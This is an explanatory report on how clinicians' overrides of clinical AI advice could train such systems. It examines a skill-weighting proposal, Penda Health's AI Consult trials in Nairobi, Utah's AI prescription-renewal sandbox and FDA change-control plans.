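| Workflow: no time or staff today | Nothing |
| Protocol: a local rule takes precedence | The description of the organisation |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The skill estimate, and perhaps the help on offer |

For a capability override, the help might be a checklist. If a nurse practitioner were unsure about starting a heart failure drug, the checklist would show that the patient's kidney function and potassium are in range, and would give a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

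The sources of an override are hard to tell apart, since clinicians rarely say that they lacked the skill. Singh and colleagues propose software that estimates the probability of each source from four clues: what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, what skilled colleagues do with the same recommendation, and any reason she gave. A small change to a dose suggests context or judgement, while sending the patient elsewhere suggests a protocol or a lack of skill. But a skilled doctor may also refer a patient for a good reason, and the software can compare a clinician with skilled colleagues only if they have already been identified.

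A modification, such as halving the recommended dose, also shows that the advice was close and which way it was off. The equation above uses neither fact, so it would treat a halved dose the same as a switch to an unrelated drug. Singh and colleagues leave open how to use the extra information.

### How intensive-care clinicians negotiate with advice

The best evidence that clinicians adjust advice as well as accept or reject it comes from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients with sepsis on screen, using records of real cases. For three of the patients, a program called the AI Clinician recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

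Seven clinicians ignored the advice every time. Three either followed it fully or made their own decision, and two always accepted at least part of it. The largest group, 12 clinicians, "negotiated" by taking some parts and leaving others. The advice had no effect on half of this group's 36 decisions, and they adopted all of it in six. In other cases they might agree to more fluid but refuse the vasopressor, or accept the treatment but change the amount.

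Some clinicians also changed the timing. One didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. In a log that recorded only the immediate order, this would appear as a rejection of the vasopressor. The software would have to record each part of the recommendation separately and track later orders.

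The clinicians' comments on amounts revealed a fault in the program. It sorted past doses into groups of roughly equal size, and because most four-hour periods involved little fluid, its recommended amounts were often tiny. One clinician had never ordered as little as 75 ml over four hours and compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Developers could have found this fault without interviews if a log had stored the amounts clinicians preferred.

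The study can't show how common negotiation is in ordinary work. The researchers picked cases in which the program's advice differed from usual practice, and all the clinicians came from one academic hospital system. Nobody knew the best treatment for these patients, so it is unclear whether the clinicians' adjustments improved on the advice.

### Thirty-five referrals against fifteen acceptances

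Singh and colleagues designed skill weighting to prevent suppression bias, the loss of correct but difficult recommendations. In their example, the system recommends that primary care clinicians start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure by about 26%. Of 50 clinicians, 35 are not confident using the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If every clinician counts equally, referral has a 35 to 15 majority and the system stops recommending the drug.

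The paper gives no values for β₀ and β₁, though it argues that skill weighting restores the right answer. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, tests that claim with assumed skills of 0.2 for the 35 clinicians who refer and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. It also assumes that the drug is better.

If each clinician's choice counts in proportion to β(κ), the drug wins when

15(β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 35(β₀ + 0.2β₁),

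which means that β₀ must be below about 0.33β₁. With a higher β₀, the 35 referrals still outvote the 15 acceptances.

In the paper's equation 7, which it uses to train the reward, the weight seems to count twice. That equation multiplies the logarithm of each choice's probability by β(κ), and the probability already contains β(κ). The drug then wins when

15(β₀ + 0.9β₁)² > 35(β₀ + 0.2β₁)²,

or when β₀ is below about 1.13β₁. The notation in equation 7 leaves κ out of the probability, so Singh and colleagues may have meant the weight to count only once. The table shows how much this matters.

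| β₀ | β₁ | Winner if the weight counts once | Winner if it counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Drug | Drug |
| 1 | 2 | Referral | Drug |
| 3 | 2 | Referral | Referral |

So the remedy works only at some settings, which someone has to choose. A developer who already knows that the drug is better can pick a low β₀, but that also gives little weight to the same 35 clinicians' overrides when they are right. For example, a newly qualified nurse practitioner may be the only person who knows that a patient has stopped taking his tablets.

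The paper's second safeguard is to give capability overrides less weight when training the reward. If the software recognised all 35 referrals as capability overrides and cut their weight to 40% of normal, the drug would win at any positive β₀ and β₁. The outcome then depends on the sorting software, which Singh and colleagues have not tested.

A more basic problem is that the equation treats low skill as randomness. β(κ) is always positive, so the equation predicts that even the least skilled clinician will choose the better action at least half the time. Yet in another of the paper's illustrations, nurse practitioners early in their careers override the drug recommendation 80% of the time. If the drug is better than what they do instead, no value of κ can produce that figure. The nurse practitioners are consistently avoiding a treatment they find difficult, not choosing at random.

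Other models can represent such a habit. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives each answer, depending on which answer is right. In a clinic, these estimates could show that a nurse practitioner refers 80% of patients who should get the drug. The method would still need a way to determine which patients should get it.

### Estimating skill and reward from the same choices

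Nobody gives the system a list of skill scores. It estimates them together with the rewards, by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the rewards fixed and estimate each clinician's skill from how well the rewards predict his or her choices.
2. Hold the skills fixed and update the rewards, giving more weight to the clinicians with higher skill.

Singh and colleagues suggest updating skill estimates weekly and reward estimates monthly, with a full re-estimate every quarter. They argue that chronic care suits this method because the same clinicians repeatedly face similar decisions. They estimate, as an illustration, that a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. The method also needs clinicians of differing skill, because it cannot distinguish a poor recommendation from a lack of skill if everyone responds alike.

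The proposal is circular because it measures skill by agreement with the model being trained. Suppose 35 of the 50 clinicians choose referral and 15 start the drug. If the system counts all 50 equally, as the paper proposes for the first four to eight weeks, referral gets the higher reward. In the next step, the 35 look skilled because the model predicts their choices well, and the other 15 look unskilled.

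If β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2, and the estimates reach 1 and 0, the referrers' share of the total weight rises from 70% to 92%. If the starting belief is instead that the 15 are skilled, the drug ends up with 68% of the weight and the 35 look unskilled. Both results are stable, but the referrers' version fits the log better because it explains 35 choices well instead of 15.

This difficulty is general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that one cannot tell from behaviour alone which part of it comes from a person's goals and which from faulty reasoning, even by preferring the simplest explanation. Separating the two requires an added assumption about what counts as good reasoning or a good result.

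Singh and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that credentials, years of experience and specialty give a rough first estimate of skill, though they intend the data to outweigh it quickly. The evidence for this proxy is mixed. Experience made no detectable difference to which bail judges beat the risk tool. In the intensive-care study, Sivaraman and colleagues found no apparent link between seniority and how clinicians used the advice, and both clinicians who always accepted some of it were senior doctors. That study did not measure skill, but it gives a reason not to infer skill from a job title. The second assumption is that patients' outcomes can show when the feedback loop has gone wrong.

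### Checking the rewards against patients' outcomes

Once the two steps have settled, developers would use cases kept out of training to compare the model's preferred actions with what happened to the patients. If those actions were associated with worse outcomes, developers would reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is skilled. Because training does not use outcomes, this check does not depend on clinicians' agreement with one another.

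The proposal depends on working out what caused each outcome, as an invented example shows. A clinic has 100 patients with severe heart failure and 100 with mild. Its clinicians refer 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild, and start the drug themselves for the rest. Among severe patients, 20% of those referred and 25% of the others are hospitalized within 90 days. Among mild patients, the rate is 5% for both groups.

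Referral is therefore better for the severe cases and makes no difference to the mild ones. Yet 17 of the 100 referred patients enter hospital, compared with 9 of the 100 who get the drug at once, so a simple comparison would make referral look almost twice as dangerous. A model that discouraged referral would then pass the check.

Comparing equally sick patients would correct this, if the records show how sick each patient was. Singh and colleagues name several statistical methods for doing so, including matching similar patients and reweighting the two groups. These methods assume that the records include everything that affected both the clinician's choice and the outcome. They also need some patients of each kind to have received each treatment. Because of selective labels, the records don't show how each patient would have done under the other treatment. Singh and colleagues call this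 work necessary but leave it to others.

If developers keep restarting with different initial assumptions until a model passes, they may find one that fits those particular patients by chance. They would need new cases for the final test, and for heart failure the outcomes may take months to arrive.

### Failures that skill weighting would not prevent

Singh and colleagues are frank that their method addresses only suppression bias. They list four other failures, some of which it could make worse.

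Skilled clinicians may share a bias because they trained in the same place or follow the same local habits. Giving their overrides more weight then spreads that bias faster than weighting all clinicians equally would. Similarly, if respected doctors override a treatment recommendation more often for patients from a minority group without a clinical reason, the model may learn to recommend that treatment less often to those patients. The proposal has no safeguard against this, and Singh and colleagues say it needs one before large-scale use.

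The method handles uncritical acceptance less well than the paper acknowledges. One clinician imagined in the paper accepts 95% of recommendations without really evaluating them. She would look highly skilled, because the system recommends whatever has the highest reward and measures skill by how well the rewards predict a clinician's choices. An experienced internist who rejects a drug because of a fact missing from the model would look less skilled. Singh and colleagues say outcomes could eventually reveal the problem, since the first clinician's acceptances would not correlate with patients' results, but the equation for estimating skill does not include outcomes.

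Overrides can also make a recommendation disappear permanently. In the paper's example, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer fewer patients to cardiology. The clinicians override referral recommendations, so the system makes fewer of them, and some patients who need a cardiologist deteriorate. Yet override rates fall, the skill estimates stabilise, and all the routine measures look good. Retraining the system on records that its own advice has changed would reinforce the error.

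The outcome check might catch this, but outcomes go missing too when patients change insurer or get treatment elsewhere. Records capture deaths and hospital stays fairly well but are weakest on gradual decline and on symptoms that only the patient notices. The check is therefore weakest where the method most needs it, because chronic care is supposed to prevent the gradual decline of a patient with heart failure.

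### Does the method need payment for outcomes?

Singh and colleagues argue that a system can learn what is good for patients only where someone measures outcomes over time and pays for good ones. When clinics earn a fee for each visit, a referral brings in more fees and reduces the first clinician's risk of blame, and nobody is penalized for the delay. A model trained on overrides from such clinics may learn that referral is better for patients when it is only more profitable.

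Their preferred alternative is ACCESS, a payment experiment in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. As they describe it, a clinic earns the outcome payment if a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. This gives a clear yes-or-no result and rewards early treatment. *CMS's ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, from the agency that runs Medicare, lists diabetes, kidney disease and disease of the arteries among the qualifying conditions, but not heart failure, the paper's main example. A patient with heart failure could still qualify if they also have a listed condition.

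The argument about fees is plausible and identifies a real weakness in override data, but it does not show that paying for outcomes is necessary. A hospital can record readmissions however it is paid, and a randomised comparison of two recommendations works under any contract. Singh and colleagues also accept that clinicians rarely treat two similar patients differently because the patients have different insurance. They think payment affects care slowly, through training, habits and whether a clinic has built the support to start a drug itself. If so, a clinic paid by the visit could reduce the problem by building that support.

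Paying for outcomes does not make overrides trustworthy either. The paper's own example of a vanished recommendation is set in an organisation with a value-based contract, a broad category that includes payment for outcomes. A yearly target may also draw attention to patients close to it and away from those too ill to reach it. When a patient does reach the target, the result shows that something worked but does not identify which of a dozen decisions was responsible.

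The reward *R* also depends on the contract under which a clinic is paid, so two identical patients could get different recommendations because their clinics earn money differently. Singh and colleagues say they want the model to learn what is clinically right, but under their equation it could learn what each contract rewards. Developers could avoid this by using the contract to explain past overrides and leaving it out when they rank treatments.

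Altitude has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells tools to improve clinicians' performance, starting with nurse practitioners. Such tools would be easier to sell if people accepted that many overrides reflect a lack of skill and that clinics should be paid for results. Venture capital firms back the company, which had raised $5.4 million by October 2025, according to STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care, an AI startup wants to guide* (2025).

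*PHTI's Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) also recommends outcome-based payment for clinical AI, but it is not independent support, because Altitude's page lists Singh as a senior adviser to the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) and co-chair of its AI task force.

The argument may be right, but the paper offers no data to test it. Singh and colleagues developed their ideas on a single platform under outcome-based contracts, so they could not see what the same system would have learned elsewhere. They acknowledge that contracts and skill tend to go together, because organisations paid for outcomes also train their staff differently. To separate the two, someone would have to run the same system in organisations with different contracts but similarly skilled clinicians, and compare the recommendations it learned with patients' results.

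## Live clinical services since 2025: does feedback improve care?

Singh and colleagues' proposal is untested, but two live services already use clinicians' responses to decide how an AI system should work. In Nairobi, the clinic network Penda Health revised a language-model tool as its staff used it, and researchers later tested the tool in a randomised trial. The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no significant effect on patients' recovery. In Utah, doctors check an AI system's early prescription renewals before the state lets it renew prescriptions alone. Neither service has yet shown how much of any benefit comes from the feedback rather than the tool itself.

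### AI Consult's graded alerts

Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's first language-model tool, introduced in February 2024, commented on a visit only when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

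The next version, AI Consult, checks every visit automatically. When a clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

- **Green** means no concern and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
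- **Red** means a possible danger and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave everything as it was, so the alert can be overridden with one click.

### What Penda changed, and why

Penda found the first four problems in this table while testing the tool, and the last two during its first month of live use.

| Problem | Change |
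|---|---|
| Advice came when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | The model checks each part of the record as the clinician finishes it |
| Acknowledging a red alert set off a check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
| Gaps in the patient's history caused too many red alerts | A more lenient threshold for history, though missing vital signs still cause a red alert |
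| Clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was coming | A green tick |
| The model asked for history that Penda does not routinely collect, or tests that it cannot do | Revised instructions and thresholds |
| Replies were slow when many clinicians used the tool at once | Faster software, with replies in under three seconds on average |

Penda sets the thresholds by giving the model written instructions and examples of red, yellow and green cases, rather than numerical cutoffs. Staff can therefore read a change and reverse it, as they could with a checklist, without retraining the model.

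From 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and stored the alerts it would have shown. Managers could compare the two groups' "left in red" rates, the share of visits in which the model's final check of at least one part of the record was red. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among the rest.

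Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and concluded that it needed to change how clinicians responded. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and each clinician received their left-in-red rate and rank among their peers. The rate then fell substantially.

A left-in-red rate is close to an override rate, so it has the same weakness as ICE's target. Clinicians can lower it by giving better care or by learning what to type to clear the alert. The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were learning. Penda at least checked the quality of the alerts before it pressed staff to heed them, but neither rate measures whether patients were better off.

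### Fewer errors, but no clear effect on recovery

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

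Those figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Treatment errors included missing follow-up plans and missing advice to the patient, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

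A randomised trial then ran from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that experts judged treatment to have failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group.

Before adjustment, the control group did slightly better, but the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients and 9% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

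The trial confirmed that the tool improves records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool made no detectable difference to whether feverish patients got antibiotics correctly or to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed the defect, and the child may need surgery. An early referral like that could make a large difference after five years but none within 14 days. This is one clinician's recollection, so it can't show how often such cases occur.

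### Were the clinicians right to override?

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel judged the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases. Even if all 195 of those decisions were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete overrides (65%) were too. Penda would have made the tool worse if it had treated those overrides as corrections. The panel may have judged some cases too harshly, since a clinician in the room can know things that aren't in the record, such as what a patient can afford, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 521.

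### Separating the tool from the feedback

Both Penda studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. The tool had already changed in response to staff, so the results reflect both the language model's advice and the revisions. The 2025 results also reflect the coaching. Korom and colleagues report that the tool's effect grew once the coaching began, but by then clinicians had also had a month's practice and the software had become faster.

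The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the records still improved, which suggests that the improvement does not depend entirely on continuous coaching. This evidence is limited because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so some of its clinicians had probably already used the tool or received coaching. If any of them were assigned to the control group and kept their new habits, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

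To measure the effect of feedback separately from the tool's, Penda would need three groups of clinicians: one without the tool, one with the original version and one with a version that staff keep revising. Suppose the three groups made diagnostic errors in 30%, 27% and 25% of visits. The tool would account for three points and the feedback for two. Detecting that two-point difference reliably would require rating about 7,500 visits in each of the two groups with the tool, and more to allow for differences between clinicians. The doctors in the 2025 study rated 5,666 visits in total.

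### Utah: review first, then autonomy

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic's AI system. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets it waive certain rules while a company tests a product. A renewal costs the patient $4, and about 190 medicines are eligible. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, asks about the patient's medical history, and then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

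The amount of human review falls in three phases:

1. A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 cases.
2. The AI sends renewals itself, and doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards.
3. The AI works alone and calls a doctor only when its own rules require it.

Accounts differ on what counts towards the 250. Healthesystems says they are the first 250 patients in the whole programme, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The second version is much stricter, because renewals of blood pressure tablets would not count towards letting the AI renew asthma inhalers without a doctor. Reaching 250 may not be enough to end doctors' approval. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors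 still had to approve every renewal, and that the authorities would allow more autonomy only if earlier results justified it.

### What the Utah figures measure

The state published data on the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and with 69% of the escalations. They thought the AI too cautious in the rest. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

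| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 disputed renewals matter most for safety. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in those cases the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement on renewals rose to 97% after a secondary review. If that review covered only the disputed renewals, the reviewers agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of them. This could mean that the first doctors were too careful or that the second review was too lenient. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians and that the state had begun an independent review.

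Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports more recent figures, for January to September 2026, from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are conducting the state's review. In 13 of the renewals reviewed so far, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of renewals reviewed.

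These totals show how slowly the AI could gain autonomy if the state counts each class of medicine separately. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed, so at most two classes could have reached 250, or at most nine if every request counts.

Agreement between the doctor and the AI is also limited evidence of safety, because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asks about a symptom, the doctor may not notice the omission. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article cited by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system sees laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. The article states that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The doctors' requests for laboratory results point to the same gap and suggest fixing it by giving the system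 those results.

Even perfect agreement on 250 cases could leave rare dangers undetected. If a doctor finds no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not appearing in any of the 1,250 reviewed cases.

An early update from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. The update does not describe any change to the AI resulting from those disagreements.

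The best-documented changes came from critics outside the programme. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board, which had not been consulted, asked for a halt. The state continued the programme but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Later Utah pilots also have stronger safeguards. For August AI's renewal service, the state added a drug list graded by risk, clearer liability terms and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

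### Do clinicians learn from outcomes?

Linking AI advice to patient outcomes helps only if someone acts on the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians data on patients' recovery that contradicted an AI's advice, and most kept trusting the advice. The evidence is harder to interpret in ordinary practice, because outcomes arrive late, one patient at a time, and have other causes too. A hospital therefore can't assume that its clinicians will notice when a system's advice stops working.

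Clinicians respond to feedback about their own work, but usually only slightly. In "audit and feedback", someone measures a professional's practice, compares it with a standard or with colleagues' practice, and reports the result back. The latest Cochrane review of the method, by Ivers and colleagues (2025), covers 292 studies. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, which would raise adherence to a guideline from 60% of patients to about 63%. A quarter of the comparisons found no improvement or a decline, and another quarter found an improvement of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave larger studies more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points.

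Penda's practice of showing clinicians their left-in-red rates was a form of audit and feedback. Its 2025 study found that the share of visits with diagnostic errors was about 5.5 percentage points lower, so typically effective coaching could explain much of that result. This comparison with the Cochrane studies is rough because most of them measured whether clinicians followed a recommended practice, not how many errors they made.

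The physicians in the 2026 experiment had to change their opinion of a source of advice, whereas people who receive audit and feedback learn how their own practice compares with a target. A hospital could combine these two kinds of learning by telling clinicians how often a system's advice on a given type of case was wrong, instead of leaving them to work it out from individual patients.

### A warehouse test of the whole loop

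The nearest controlled test of learning from overrides comes from warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm generated instructions for which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a larger box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, trained a model on past packages to predict when a worker would switch. They then changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance.

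The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among packages that they expected workers to move to a larger box, the share actually moved fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. This design isolated the effect of building workers' deviations into the algorithm. Neither Penda nor Utah has compared revised and unrevised versions of its system in this way.

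There are good reasons to doubt the result would carry over to medicine. Alibaba knew within minutes how long each package took, while a hospital may wait months for an outcome. Selective labels were also a much smaller problem for Alibaba, because engineers can calculate whether the items in a large box would have fitted in the small one.

Warehouses and clinics also have different aims. Sun and colleagues found that some workers deviated because they had information the algorithm lacked, and others because its instructions were hard to carry out. Accommodating both makes sense in a warehouse, where an oversized box wastes only some cardboard and space. In medicine, dropping advice because it is hard to carry out would be suppression bias.

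### When disagreeing is a legal risk

Clinicians also have to consider how an override will look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock jury experiments in which a radiologist missed an abnormality on a scan. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time if it was a brain bleed and 78.7% if it was lung cancer. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

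The percentages overstate the effect of the AI's warning, because some jurors would have ruled against the radiologist anyway. A simulated case also leaves out much of a real trial, and there are few precedents to show what courts will do. But it is plausible that the warning made jurors more likely to rule against the radiologist, and that knowing the AI's error rate made them less likely to do so.

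In an invented example, an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding, but only 10 of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist dismisses 89 of the flags and is right about 88 of them. A jury will see only the one she got wrong. Unless jurors learn the AI's error rate, nine false flags in ten, they may think that she ignored a reliable warning.

If she fears a lawsuit, she may order a follow-up scan for all 100 patients. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. It would also make the log misleading, because the log would record 100 acceptances and none of her doubts. Linking the log to patient outcomes would correct this, since the extra scans would show that 90 patients had no bleed. But when following the advice does not reveal whether it was right, as with many treatments, her disagreement would be lost.

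Automated renewals raise the opposite problem, because there may be no clinician to blame. Nonalgorithmic describes responsibility in Utah as divided among the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. If patients find it hard to bring a complaint, Doctronic and the state may never learn of some errors.

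### Changes that a US regulator approves in advance

Penda could rewrite its instructions to the model whenever it wanted, but medical device makers in the United States often can't change their products as freely, because a significant change may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has let makers describe future changes in their first application, in a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision.

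The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- **A description of the changes.** It should be specific enough for the maker to test each one. The description also covers whether updates will be automatic and whether they will reach every hospital or only some.
- **A protocol for making them.** It explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance, and a version that fails must not go into use.
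- **An assessment of their impact.** It compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers what several changes might do together.

A maker could use a plan to retrain a model on newer scans or to make it work with another manufacturer's scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not, for instance, turn software that advises a radiologist into software that issues a diagnosis on its own.

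Some of Penda's revisions would fit such a plan. A maker could promise to adjust the threshold for red alerts only within stated limits, and only as long as the alerts still caught a specified share of the dangerous errors in a test set. Replacing GPT-4o with another company's model would be harder to describe in advance, because the new model might fail in unfamiliar ways.

A plan also doesn't solve the problem of a model's advice changing the records it is later tested on. The retrained warning-sign alert from the earlier example could pass its test on recent records and still cause harm, so the protocol would need a safeguard such as a staged release.

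It is unclear whether these rules apply to Doctronic. AP reports that the company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and that its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### Who keeps watching after launch?

A plan for safe changes depends on someone noticing that a change is needed. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This goes further than the finding, because a hospital may monitor a system without describing it in a paper. Still, monitoring was probably not a priority if the studies reported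 doctors' role in development but not in oversight after launch.

Penda shows that such oversight is possible. Its managers could see the model's output and the clinician's final record for more than 8,000 checks a day, and staff quickly reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm.

Utah requires doctors to keep reviewing prescriptions in a newer pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a random 10% check would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error. That may be adequate for acne cream, but a service that renews heart drugs would need to check more prescriptions or focus on the riskiest ones.
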